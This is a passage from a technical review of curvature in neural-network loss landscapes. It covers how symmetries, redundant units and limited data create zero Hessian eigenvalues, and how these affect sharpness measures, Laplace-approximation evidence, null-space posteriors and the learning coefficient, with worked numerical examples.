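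The Fisher information matrix measures how much a step changes the predictions, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it is singular in overparameterised networks, so it has no inverse and is not a valid metric. At an exact fit under squared loss with unit noise variance, it equals H. If the pseudo-inverse H⁺ replaces the missing inverse, the trace of H⁺H is the rank of H, which doesn't depend on how large the positive eigenvalues are.

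### Sharpness for transformers

Rescaling is only a small part of a transformer's symmetry. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that adaptive sharpness fails to predict generalisation in transformers because it does not account for the invertible-matrix symmetries of attention. They note that these symmetries make half of an attention layer's parameters redundant if the queries, keys and values are as wide as the token vectors. This describes a layer with a single head, and the redundant share is much smaller with many narrow heads.

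Their measure, geodesic sharpness, is the largest rise in loss over paths of limited length that start perpendicular to the orbit. The paths are geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines under a metric compatible with the symmetry. With w₂ ignored and changes measured relative to each weight, the three-parameter model has only one such path, along which a and w₁ both grow by a factor of e^τ. The loss becomes ½(e^(2τ) − 1)² wherever on the orbit the path starts. Adaptive sharpness follows a straight line, multiplying both weights by 1 + τ. At τ = 0.1 the two losses are about 0.0245 and 0.0221, and the gap widens for longer steps. Da Silva and colleagues found that the higher-order terms behind this gap were crucial for recovering a correlation with generalisation.

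The perpendicular condition excludes steps along the orbit but still allows steps in data-null directions. These rarely determine the largest rise, because the loss is flat along them to second order. The choice of metric also remains open. Suppose the target is kx₁, so aw₁ = k. A metric with entries 1/a² and 1/w₁² gives S⁻¹H a trace of 2k², while one with entries w₁² and a² gives 2 for every k. Da Silva and colleagues consider both kinds of metric in their diagonal networks. Both traces are constant along an orbit, but the choice of metric affects whether networks with different targets count as equally flat.

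Orbit directions already contribute zero to the trace, so removing them does not make it invariant. Miyagawa defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the space of orbits, which depends on the metric chosen for that space.

### Whether flatter networks generalise better

The evidence linking flatness to generalisation is mixed, even for invariant measures. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between sharpness and validation loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) covers larger models, mostly transformers, including fine-tuned language models and networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. It finds that adaptive sharpness does not correlate well with generalisation. In several cases, the sharper networks had lower error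 on data from outside the training distribution.

That study found that sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. The stability bound makes this plausible, since a higher learning rate lowers the largest trace at which SGD can settle. If the learning rate also affects test error in some other way, sharpness and test error can be correlated without either causing the other, and the sign of the correlation can differ between experiments.

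Geodesic sharpness correlated more strongly with generalisation than adaptive sharpness did, but the sign of the correlation differed between vision and language models. Da Silva and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For 72 vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet, the correlation was −0.71 or −0.70, depending on the metric, compared with −0.41 for adaptive sharpness. These negative values mean that sharper models generalised better. For 35 language models, the correlations were positive, at 0.28 and 0.38, compared with about 0 for adaptive sharpness. Removing the ambiguity due to symmetry therefore made sharpness more informative in these experiments, but the results did not support a general rule that flatter minima generalise better.

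### What new data do to the trace

At an exact fit under squared loss, the trace equals the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the training inputs. Miyagawa proves the corresponding identity for quotient flatness. In the three-parameter model with w₂ = 0, an input (x₁, x₂) contributes

(a² + w₁²)x₁² + a²x₂².

If x₂ acquires variance s² and the distribution of x₁ stays the same, the data zero becomes a²s² and the trace rises by that amount. The rise depends on the position on the orbit, as the table above shows for s = 1.

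New examples can make a zero eigenvalue positive and still lower the trace, because the loss is an average. Suppose the training set contains only the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a = w₁ = 1. The eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 0. If we add two copies of the input (0, 1) with target 0, the model still fits, but the eigenvalues become 1, ½ and 0, and the trace falls from 2 to 1.5. The new examples constrain w₂ but halve the weight of the old ones. If the loss were a sum, adding examples could not lower the trace as long as the fit stayed exact.

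As long as the fit stays exact, new inputs can lift only data zeros, not orbit or redundancy zeros.

### Dividing by the number of parameters

Some comparisons use the average eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by the number of parameters p. A random step of fixed length r raises the loss by about ½r² times this average. With more null directions, more of the step lies along directions where the loss does not change.

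Adding null directions therefore lowers the average eigenvalue even if nothing else changes. The three-parameter model at a = w₁ = 1 has trace 2 and average eigenvalue 0.67. The seven-parameter version with a dead unit computes the same function and has the same trace, but its average eigenvalue is 0.29. Adding more dead units would bring the average arbitrarily close to zero. So a lower average in a wider network is not evidence that its function is less sensitive to the parameters that matter.

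Dividing the trace by the number of positive eigenvalues avoids this problem but makes the average sensitive to very small eigenvalues. If s rises from 0 to 0.01, the three-parameter model gains a positive eigenvalue of 0.0001. The trace hardly changes, but the average over positive eigenvalues falls from 2 to about 1. In a real spectrum with no clear gap, this average depends on the threshold for counting an eigenvalue as positive.

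### Splitting a unit into copies

Redundancy can change the positive eigenvalues as well as add zeros. Sareen and colleagues analyse splitting one unit into m copies, each with the same incoming weights and a fraction αᵢ of the outgoing weights. Each outgoing weight becomes m weights with the same output derivative as the original, so the outgoing weights' total contribution to the trace is multiplied by m. The output derivative for each incoming weight of copy i is multiplied by αᵢ, so the incoming weights' total contribution is multiplied by Σαᵢ².

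For an even split, every αᵢ is 1/m and the new trace is

rest + mQ + P/m,

where P and Q are again the sums of the incoming and outgoing diagonal entries. This is lower than the original trace if m lies between 1 and P/Q, and lowest at m = √(P/Q) if we treat m as continuous. The largest reductions are therefore available when the incoming weights have much more curvature than the outgoing ones.

Sareen and colleagues prove that the nonzero eigenvalues after the split are those of HK, where K is a diagonal matrix with entries m for outgoing weights, Σαᵢ² for incoming weights and 1 for all others. If H has full rank and the unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights, an even split gives det K = 1 and so preserves the pseudo-determinant, the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. Under the same conditions, an uneven split raises it.

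A single tanh unit, f(x) = a·tanh(wx), shows the effect. Let a = 8 and w = 1, and suppose the unit exactly fits the training data at two inputs, x = 1 and x = 2. Then P is about 6.28 and Q is about 0.75.

| Split of the outgoing weight | Parameters | Trace | Product of nonzero eigenvalues | Trace per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 7.04 | 1.41 | 3.52 |
| three equal copies | 6 | 4.36 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
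| nine equal copies | 18 | 7.49 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| two copies, 90% and 10% | 4 | 6.66 | 2.32 | 1.67 |

Three copies bring the two positive eigenvalues closer together, from 6.83 and 0.21 to 4.01 and 0.35. Gradient descent then progresses more evenly in the two directions. With nine copies, the trace exceeds its original value, but the trace per parameter continues to fall because of the 16 zero eigenvalues.

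The product of nonzero eigenvalues can change when the theorem's conditions don't hold. If a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, splitting it evenly into two copies divides the product by 2⁹ = 512. For a ReLU or linear unit, the rescaling symmetry already gives H a zero eigenvalue, so the full-rank condition fails. In the three-parameter model at a = w₁ = 1, an even split into two copies raises the only positive eigenvalue from 2 to 2.5.

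For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the trace formula also shows that splitting a unit cannot reduce the trace more than rescaling can. An even split into m copies changes P and Q exactly as rescaling by c² = m does, and both give a minimum trace of 2√(PQ). Splitting matters more for a tanh unit, which has no rescaling symmetry to move curvature between its incoming and outgoing weights.

Sareen and colleagues tested their formulas by training small student networks to reproduce the outputs of a smaller teacher. They chose an activation function for which all global minima are related by splitting and permutation. At zero loss, the student's trace, pseudo-determinant and conditioning matched the predictions to within 0.03 per cent. They also applied a split directly to a sigmoid network, expanding it from 32 to 187 hidden units, and the results again matched almost exactly.

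Their other experiments tested whether wider networks have better-conditioned minima. Conditioning means how similar the positive eigenvalues are in size, measured for example by the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean.

| Networks | Task | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected, ReLU or sigmoid | match a teacher with 8 hidden units | 8 to 64 |
| convolutional | match a 32-channel teacher, or classify CIFAR-10 | 32 to 256 channels |
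| transformer | match a teacher trained on *Alice in Wonderland* | token vectors of 32 to 128 entries |
| fully connected | predict Californian house prices from 200 examples | 16 to 128 |

In the teacher–student experiments, the largest eigenvalue and conditioning improved with width. Conditioning also improved with width when the networks trained directly on data. Wider fully connected students needed fewer training steps to match the teacher. This agrees with the theory, which proves that better-conditioned minima exist but not that training finds them. For these larger comparisons, Sareen and colleagues computed the top 100 Hessian eigenvalues, or 50 for the transformer, so the results mainly describe the upper end of the spectrum. They measured optimisation but did not measure error on new data.

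### From many flat directions to good generalisation

A common argument for flat minima is that a network with many flat directions effectively uses few parameters, so it computes a simple function, and simple functions generalise well. Whether this argument holds depends on where the flat directions come from.

Orbit directions cannot distinguish two trained networks of the same architecture, because both networks generically have the same number of them. For the attention heads of transformers with GELU, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, state that only the identity transformation leaves generic parameter settings unchanged, so every orbit through such a setting has the full dimension of the symmetry group. The number does differ between architectures, but replacing tanh with ReLU adds one orbit zero per hidden unit without making the function any simpler.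 *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes part of the degeneracy of the loss to the parameterisation rather than the function.

Data-null directions are directions in parameter space that the training data don't constrain, and there are more of them when there is less data. Their number doesn't indicate good generalisation. If it did, deleting training examples would be a way to improve a network. The three-parameter model gives a counterexample. At a = w₁ = 1, the settings w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 5 both fit the training data and have the same Hessian, and therefore the same trace and null space. On new inputs where x₂ has variance 1 and the target is still x₁, their losses are 0 and 12.5.

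One might try to connect flatness to generalisation through smoothness, since a function that changes slowly between training inputs is less likely to make large errors there. Miyagawa proves such a result. At an exact fit, the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to the input is at most

(Λ²C²/ρ²) × quotient flatness,

where Λ is the largest singular value of the first-layer weight matrix, ρ is the length of the shortest training input and C is a constant that relates first-layer gradients to gradients on the space of orbits. In the example, the squared input gradient is 1 at w₂ = 0 and 26 at w₂ = 5, while the ordinary trace is 2 in both cases. The bound can cover both only because Λ² also rises from 1 to 26. The size of the weights accounts for the difference, not the flatness of the loss. Dinh and colleagues add that input gradients depend on how one scales the inputs, so smoothness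 is not independent of the choice of units either.

Redundancy directions are the best support for the argument. If a unit is dead or duplicated, a smaller network can compute the same function, and it is reasonable to call that function simpler. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* makes a related case for networks that discard differences between inputs. Commenters raised several objections:

- If some training examples add no independent constraint, the cause may be redundant data and not information that the network has lost.
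- Information loss can lower the rank, but a low rank does not prove information loss. The author accepted that the claim was only a strong suggestion. The commenter also warned that information loss could become little more than another name for low rank.
- The number of flat directions is not enough to determine how large a low-loss region is. The steepness of the other directions can make a large difference once a prior limits the size of the weights.

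The author's own experiments also gave little support. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the dimension of the solution set was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. A later update reported that greater overparameterisation made rank-deficient solutions less likely and generalisation more consistent between runs. These were informal experiments on very small problems, but the argument predicts the opposite trend.

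The number of redundancy directions also depends on the parameters, not only on the function they represent. At an exact fit, a redundant tanh unit with m incoming parameters adds m + 1 null directions if it splits an outgoing weight with an identical unit, but only m if its outgoing weight is zero and its incoming weights are generic.

Whether a simple function generalises well depends on the target. Sareen and colleagues suggest that fitting noisy labels exactly usually takes many more units than representing a simple underlying function. In a wide network, the simple function would then leave more units redundant and occupy a larger volume of parameter space, so training would be more likely to find it. On this view, simplicity explains both the flatness and the generalisation, and flatness does not cause the generalisation. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

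Even then, the simple function generalises only if it matches the target. If the target in the three-parameter model were x₁ + 5x₂ instead of x₁, the training data would be the same, because x₂ is always zero there. The fit with w₂ = 5 would now generalise and the simpler fit with w₂ = 0 would not, but their Hessians would still be identical.

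## What each source does to the determinant and to Bayesian evidence

The determinant of the Hessian is the product of its eigenvalues, so a single zero makes it zero, whether that zero comes from a symmetry or from the data. When all the eigenvalues at a minimum are positive, the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with volume proportional to 1/√(det H). Bayesian model comparison uses such volumes, but if any eigenvalue is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume. Two common fixes are damping, which adds a small positive number to every eigenvalue, and the pseudo-determinant, which leaves the zeros out of the product.

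### Damping counts the zeros

If H has k zero eigenvalues and we add δ > 0 to every eigenvalue, then

log det(H + δI) = Σ log(λ + δ) + k·log δ,

where the sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues λ. Kristiadi and colleagues describe damping as the usual way to handle a singular Fisher matrix in practice, because it is numerically stable.

When δ is small, the term k·log δ can dominate the result. At δ = 10⁻⁴, each zero lowers the log-determinant by 9.2. The table shows the effect at a = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, where s² is again the variance of x₂:

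| Model | k | log det(H + δI) | log det(I + H/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parameters, s = 0 | 2 | −17.7 | 9.9 |
| Seven parameters, with the dead unit, s = 0 | 6 | −54.6 | 9.9 |
| Three parameters, s = 0.01 | 1 | −17.0 | 10.6 |
| Three parameters, s = 1 | 1 | −8.5 | 19.1 |

The first two models compute the same function, but the one with the dead unit looks far flatter. Symmetries distort comparisons between architectures in the same way. Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network has 256 rescaling zeros, which a tanh network of the same size lacks. These zeros lower the log-determinant by about 2,400 at δ = 10⁻⁴ and about 3,500 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

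Data zeros distort comparisons between data sets. Suppose a network with one output and several thousand parameters is trained on 1,000 examples, and adding another 1,000 turns 1,000 zeros into eigenvalues of about 0.01. At δ = 10⁻⁴, this change alone raises the log-determinant by about 4,600. The minimum looks much sharper only because the data now constrain more directions.

The choice of δ can also change which of two Hessians has the larger damped determinant. A Hessian with eigenvalues 100, 0 and 0 has a larger damped determinant than one with eigenvalues 0.1, 0.1 and 0 at δ = 10⁻³, but a smaller one at δ = 10⁻⁵.

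Subtracting p·log δ from log det(H + δI), where p is the number of parameters, gives log det(I + H/δ), the last column of the table. A zero eigenvalue adds log 1 = 0 to this quantity, so the dead unit no longer affects it. New data still raise it, and it still changes along an orbit. For example, at s = 0 it rises from 9.9 at a = w₁ = 1 to 13.8 at a = 10 and w₁ = 0.1.

### The pseudo-determinant changes along an orbit

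The pseudo-determinant has no term that counts zeros, but it too depends on the position on the orbit. In the three-parameter model with w₂ = 0 and s > 0, it is

(a² + w₁²)·a²s²,

which is 2s² at a = w₁ = 1 and 10,001s² at a = 10 and w₁ = 0.1.

To remove this dependence, we can measure curvature in terms of the function instead of the parameters. The function has two coefficients, aw₁ and aw₂. Let D be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to a, w₁ and w₂. At w₂ = 0 it is

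| | a | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **aw₁** | w₁ | a | 0 |
| **aw₂** | 0 | 0 | a |

At an exact fit, H = DᵀCD, where C = E[xxᵀ] is the Hessian with respect to the coefficients. H has the same nonzero eigenvalues as C·DDᵀ, so if C is invertible and the rows of D are independent, the pseudo-determinant of H is det C · det(DDᵀ). Dividing it by det(DDᵀ) = (a² + w₁²)a² gives det C = s² at both settings.

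The correction needs C to be invertible, so it fails when there is a data zero. At s = 0, the pseudo-determinant is a² + w₁², and dividing by det(DDᵀ) gives 1/a², which still changes along the orbit. We have to drop aw₂ from the list of coefficients because the data do not constrain it. This leaves D = (w₁, a, 0), and the quotient is then 1 everywhere on the orbit.

The pseudo-determinant also jumps when a zero eigenvalue becomes nonzero. At a = w₁ = 1, it is 2 for s = 0 but 0.0002 for s = 0.01. New data that barely constrain w₂ therefore make the minimum look 10,000 times flatter by this measure. In a trained network, the result depends on the threshold below which eigenvalues count as zero.

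Sareen and colleagues interpret the pseudo-determinant as giving the volume around a minimum "modulo symmetry directions". This is the size of a cross-section and leaves out how far the flat directions extend. In the three-parameter model without w₂, the valley of low loss is about 7 times narrower at a = 10 and w₁ = 0.1 than at a = w₁ = 1, but the same relative change in a also covers about 7 times more length along the orbit there. The two effects cancel, so equal relative changes in a cover equal areas of the valley. A larger pseudo-determinant at one point of an orbit therefore does not mean that less volume lies near that part of the orbit.

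### The Laplace approximation and its evidence formula

Bayesian inference combines a prior, the probability distribution over parameters before the data are seen, with the likelihood of the data to give the posterior. The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the average likelihood of the data under the prior. A good fit raises the evidence, but the evidence is lower if only a small fraction of the prior probability is on parameters that fit well.

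For a neural network the exact integral is intractable. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, using the second derivatives there. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) gives the resulting formula for the evidence Z:

log Z ≈ log-likelihood + log prior density + (p/2)·log 2π − ½·log det Q,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the peak.

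Suppose the n examples have unit noise variance and the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α for each parameter. The number α is the prior precision. If we use the Gauss–Newton matrix G in place of the Hessian, then Q = nG + αI. The factor n appears because the likelihood sums over examples while L is an average. Let gᵢ be the eigenvalues of G and θ the parameters at the peak. Inserting the prior gives

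log Z ≈ log-likelihood − (α/2)‖θ‖² − ½ Σ log(1 + ngᵢ/α).

The ith term of the last sum compares the prior variance along the ith eigenvector, 1/α, with the approximate posterior variance, 1/(ngᵢ + α). If gᵢ = 0, the two variances are equal for any number of examples, so the term is zero. A null direction therefore doesn't lower the evidence through the determinant, whether it comes from a symmetry, a redundant unit or limited data. The dead unit in the seven-parameter model lowers the evidence only through ‖θ‖², which its weights c = 1 and b = −1 raise from 2 to 4.

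### One function, several values of the evidence

The exact evidence integrates over all parameter settings, so it cannot depend on which point of an orbit training reached. The Laplace formula does, because rescaling preserves the likelihood but changes both ‖θ‖² and the eigenvalues. Pal and Rai (2026) prove this dependence in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* for the model c·ReLU(ax) with positive weights and inputs, which behaves like the running example without w₂.

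It also changes the prior precision that users of the method typically choose by maximising log Z. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α‖θ‖² = Σ ngᵢ/(ngᵢ + α).

The right-hand side counts the directions that the data determine well. A null direction adds nothing to the count, and each direction with ngᵢ far above α adds almost 1. In the three-parameter model with s = 0, only one direction counts, so α is close to 1/‖θ‖². With n = 1,000 the results are:

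| | a = w₁ = 1 | a = 10, w₁ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant term of log Z at α = 1 | −3.8 | −5.8 |
| Norm term of log Z at α = 1 | −1.0 | −50.0 |
| α that maximises log Z | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Variance of the prediction on (0, 1) at that α, in the linearised model | 2 | 10,001 |

The two settings compute the same function and use the same data, but the uncertainties they give for an input with x₂ = 1 differ by a factor of 5,000.

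Pal and Rai measured the effect in a ReLU network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. They made 20 rescaled copies of the network by multiplying each unit's incoming weights by a random factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Across the copies, the chosen prior precision varied by a factor of 4.1, the log evidence by about 35,000, and individual predicted probabilities by as much as 0.26.

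Rescaling could also change which of two models had the higher evidence. After removing the effect of scale, a network of width 64 trained on CIFAR-10 had a log evidence 12,400 higher than one of width 128. With mild random rescaling of the wider network and strong rescaling of the narrower one, the standard formula gave the wider network higher evidence in all 400 comparisons.

Their repair is to let the prior precision be a matrix that changes along the orbit in the same way as the Hessian, the condition that also makes sharpness measures invariant. In practice, they first rescale every unit until the length s of its incoming weights and bias and the length t of its outgoing weights satisfy

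s^(1−γ) = t^γ,

and then apply the usual formula. At γ = ½ the two lengths are equal. The evidence is then constant on each orbit, but it depends on γ, which they also choose by maximising the evidence. On Fashion-MNIST this selected γ = 0.25, not the balanced value.

At an exact minimum with weight decay, every ReLU unit has s = t, so the ambiguity should matter most when training uses no weight decay or stops early. The experiments fit this explanation. For three residual networks on CIFAR-100, the trained weights were close to the standard form and the repair hardly changed the predictions. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the standard method was 77 per cent accurate with an average confidence of 53 per cent, and the repair raised the confidence to 64 per cent while barely changing the accuracy.

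### Which null directions make predictions uncertain

Since every null direction has the same posterior width, the evidence formula cannot separate the three sources. Predictions can. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, argue that using G amounts to replacing the network with its linear approximation at the trained parameters, so one should also predict with that linear model. The variance of its output on an input x is

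Σ (∇f(x)·uᵢ)²/(ngᵢ + α) + ‖P∇f(x)‖²/α,

where the sum runs over the unit eigenvectors uᵢ with gᵢ > 0, and P is the projection onto the null space of G.

To first order, a step along an orbit or redundancy direction doesn't change the output on any input, so these directions add nothing to the variance. Data-null directions add nothing on the training inputs, where ∇f(x) is perpendicular to the whole null space, but they can add variance on other inputs. In the seven-parameter model with n = 1,000 and α = 1, the variance is about 0.001 on the training input (1, 0) and about 1.001 on the new input (1, 1). The difference comes entirely from w₂. The dead unit adds nothing to either figure, even though its four parameters keep their prior width.

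The amount of variance depends on the prior, because the prior supplies the inner product used to define the data part of the null space. Changing w₂ from 0 to 5 raises the variance that the null directions add on (1, 1) from 1 to 13.5. This is because, at w₂ = 5, a unit step along (−5, 5, −2), the null direction perpendicular to the rescaling generator, changes the output by 27/√54.

### Why straight steps along null directions underfit

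Sampled Laplace draws parameters from the Gaussian and runs the actual network with them instead of using the linear model. It often fits the training data badly. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, traced this problem to the null space.

For a set of inputs 𝒳, they define the 𝒳-reparameterisations of a weight vector as all weight vectors that give the same outputs on every input in 𝒳. If 𝒳 is the training set, these include weight vectors on the same symmetry orbit and weight vectors that change the function on other inputs. If 𝒳 contains every possible input, only weight vectors that preserve the whole function remain. They prove that a distribution over the training-set reparameterisations connected to the trained network has zero predictive variance on the training inputs. It has positive variance on a new input if some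 of those weight vectors give different outputs for that input. This result expresses the distinction between data-null directions and the rest of the null space for steps of any size.

In a nonlinear network, the weight settings that produce the same training outputs usually form a curved surface. The Gaussian has its full prior width along the straight null directions, so its samples leave that surface. In the linear model, this width does no harm because moving along the null directions leaves the training outputs exactly the same.

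The effect can be large in the three-parameter model. At a = w₁ = 1 and α = 1, a step of length t along the rescaling generator changes the product aw₁ from 1 to 1 − t²/2. Since t has variance 1, the average output on the training input (1, 0) falls to ½, and the average loss is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for predicting zero everywhere.

Redundancy directions can cause the same problem. The dead unit in the seven-parameter model is inactive at the trained parameters, but sampling its weights and bias makes it active on the training input (5, 0) about 42 per cent of the time. Sampling w₂ does not affect the fit because x₂ is zero on every training input. Sampling along data-null directions that exist only because examples are scarce usually affects the fit, since these directions preserve the training outputs only to first order.

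Increasing the prior precision reduces the damage but removes useful uncertainty. At α = 100, the average output on (1, 0) recovers to 0.995, while the variance from w₂ on (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.01. Roy and colleagues report the same trade-off in larger networks. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) warns that directions with weak but positive curvature can also shift the average prediction when samples pass through the nonlinear network.

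To test their explanation, Roy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and computed G from subsets of the training data. As they used more examples, the rank of G rose and the sampled networks fitted the training data better. They attribute the better fit to the smaller null space. However, each added example also raises or preserves the positive eigenvalues of the summed matrix, which narrows the Gaussian in the other directions, so the result is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems. The experiment also cannot show that symmetries specifically are responsible, because every orbit direction stays in the null space as examples are added.

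They also tested a method called Laplace diffusion, which takes many small random steps, recomputes G along the way and moves only in directions outside its null space. Test accuracy was:

| Data | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

All three methods used the prior precision that worked best for sampled Laplace, so linearised Laplace might do better with one tuned for it. Laplace diffusion avoids the null space, including the data-null directions that should signal unfamiliar inputs. It did not clearly improve on the single trained network at recognising such inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.911 against the network's 0.907 for digits versus clothing, and 0.862 against 0.878 for CIFAR-10 versus photographs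 of house numbers.

### Posteriors inside the null space

Later work from the same group, *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024), does the opposite and samples within the null space. It uses a Gaussian with variance 1/α in every null direction of G and zero variance in the directions orthogonal to them. Under the linear model, predictions on the training inputs then have zero variance. Predictions on a new input have positive variance if adding that input's rows to the training Jacobian raises its rank, which is also the test for data zeros.

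The null space of G is too large to store, so the method projects random vectors onto it. A vector lies in this null space exactly when it lies in the null space of every batch's contribution to G. Repeatedly projecting onto each batch's null space in turn therefore converges to the projection onto the null space of G. The method works for vision transformers with 28 million parameters.

Setting the variance to zero in all other directions can remove substantial uncertainty when curvature is weak. In the three-parameter model with s = 0.01, n = 1,000, α = 1 and a = w₁ = 1, the data barely constrain w₂, and the usual Laplace variance along it is 0.91. The projected posterior sets this variance to 0 because the eigenvalue is not exactly zero. Miani and colleagues bound the difference between the usual and projected covariance matrices by 1/(τ + α), where τ is the smallest positive eigenvalue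 of nG, so the bound is useful only if τ is large.

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, keep both parts and learn one variance for the null space and another for its complement, while also training the network. If the null space has dimension R, the log-determinant of the covariance is

2R·log σ_null + 2(p − R)·log σ_rest,

where the two σ are the standard deviations. R appears in the training objective, but the null directions cost nothing there if σ_null equals the prior's standard deviation, as in the Laplace formula. Training also evaluates samples with the actual network, so it can reduce σ_null if straight null steps spoil the fit.

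Their null space differs from that of G because it contains the directions that leave each example's loss unchanged to first order, which imposes one condition per example instead of one per output. At an exact fit under squared loss, every example's loss has zero gradient, so the null space contains all directions. With cross-entropy the gradients never vanish, but the null space still includes directions that change the class scores without changing any example's loss to first order.

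The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes a posterior in the null space of G as sampling all the ways a prediction could be wrong while the model still explains the data. This description fits data-null directions, but the null space usually also contains orbit and redundancy directions, and moving along those doesn't change any prediction to first order.

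### BIC and the learning coefficient

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, simplifies the evidence for large n to

log Z ≈ log-likelihood − ½p·log n.

BIC assumes that the best parameter setting is unique and that the Hessian there has no zero eigenvalues. The Laplace formula shows why BIC fails when there are null directions. For large n, ½·log(1 + ngᵢ/α) grows as ½·log n if gᵢ is positive and stays at zero if gᵢ is zero. The penalty is therefore about ½r·log n, where r is the rank of G. The seven-parameter model with s = 0 has r = 1, so at n = 1,000 this penalty is 3.5, while BIC's penalty is 24.2.

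Replacing p with r is still not enough, because a zero eigenvalue does not guarantee a flat direction. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, uses the learning coefficient ν instead. Under the prior, the probability that a parameter setting has expected loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^ν for small ε, up to powers of log(1/ε). The evidence is then

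log Z ≈ log-likelihood − ν·log n + (m − 1)·log log n,

where the log-likelihood is that of the best parameters and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, ν = p/2 and m = 1, which gives BIC.

When suitable coordinates turn the loss into a sum of separate terms, each direction contributes separately to ν. For example, if the loss rises as t⁴ along a direction, it stays below ε over a width proportional to ε^(1/4), so that direction contributes ¼.

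| Growth of the loss | Contribution to ν | Example |
|---|---|---|
| second power | 1/2 | any direction with positive curvature |
| third power | 1/3 | moving apart the boundaries of two identical ReLU units |
| fourth power | 1/4 | moving apart the incoming weights of two identical tanh units |
| none | 0 | a symmetry orbit, a unit that is dead on all possible inputs, or w₂ if x₂ is always zero |

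All but the first row have zero eigenvalues at an exact fit, and the Laplace formula treats them alike.

Consider two tanh units without biases that fit the target tanh(x). The learning coefficient can differ between points of the solution set, and the smallest value determines the evidence for large n:

| Exact fit | Zero eigenvalues | BIC, p/2 | Laplace, r/2 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
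| Two identical units, each with outgoing weight ½ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One unit with outgoing weight 0 and a different incoming weight | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Shifting outgoing weight between identical units leaves the loss exactly unchanged and contributes nothing. Moving their incoming weights apart contributes ¼, which BIC overstates and the Laplace formula leaves out.

The same 1/4 appears in Sareen and colleagues' result on the chance of initialising a network close to a global minimum. For networks with one input and one output, their lower bound on how much adding a unit changes this chance contains the factor ε^(1/4). The bound also grows roughly as the square of the width, so it shows an increase only if the network is wide enough for the chosen ε.

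The contributions do not add up in this way where flat directions cross. Suppose the target of the model aw₁x₁ is zero, so the loss is ½a²w₁². At a = w₁ = 0, both Hessian eigenvalues are zero and the loss is constant along each axis. The area around this point where the loss is below ε shrinks as √ε·log(1/ε), so ν is ½ and the multiplicity is 2. Counting the two axes as independent flat directions would incorrectly give ν = 0.

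The learning coefficient also describes only the limit of many examples, with the expected loss in place of the training loss. In that limit, zeros caused by having too few examples have disappeared. When curvature is weak, it can take many examples to approach the limit. With s = 0.01, α = 1 and a = w₁ = 1, the direction w₂ eventually contributes ½·log n to the penalty, but at n = 1,000 it contributes only 0.05 in the Laplace formula, compared with 3.5 under BIC. Its contribution grows at the full rate only when n is well above 10,000.

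Pal and Rai point to two criteria, WBIC and sBIC, that account for singular models. Their own fix makes the Laplace evidence constant along ReLU orbits, but they do not claim it gives the correct growth with n.
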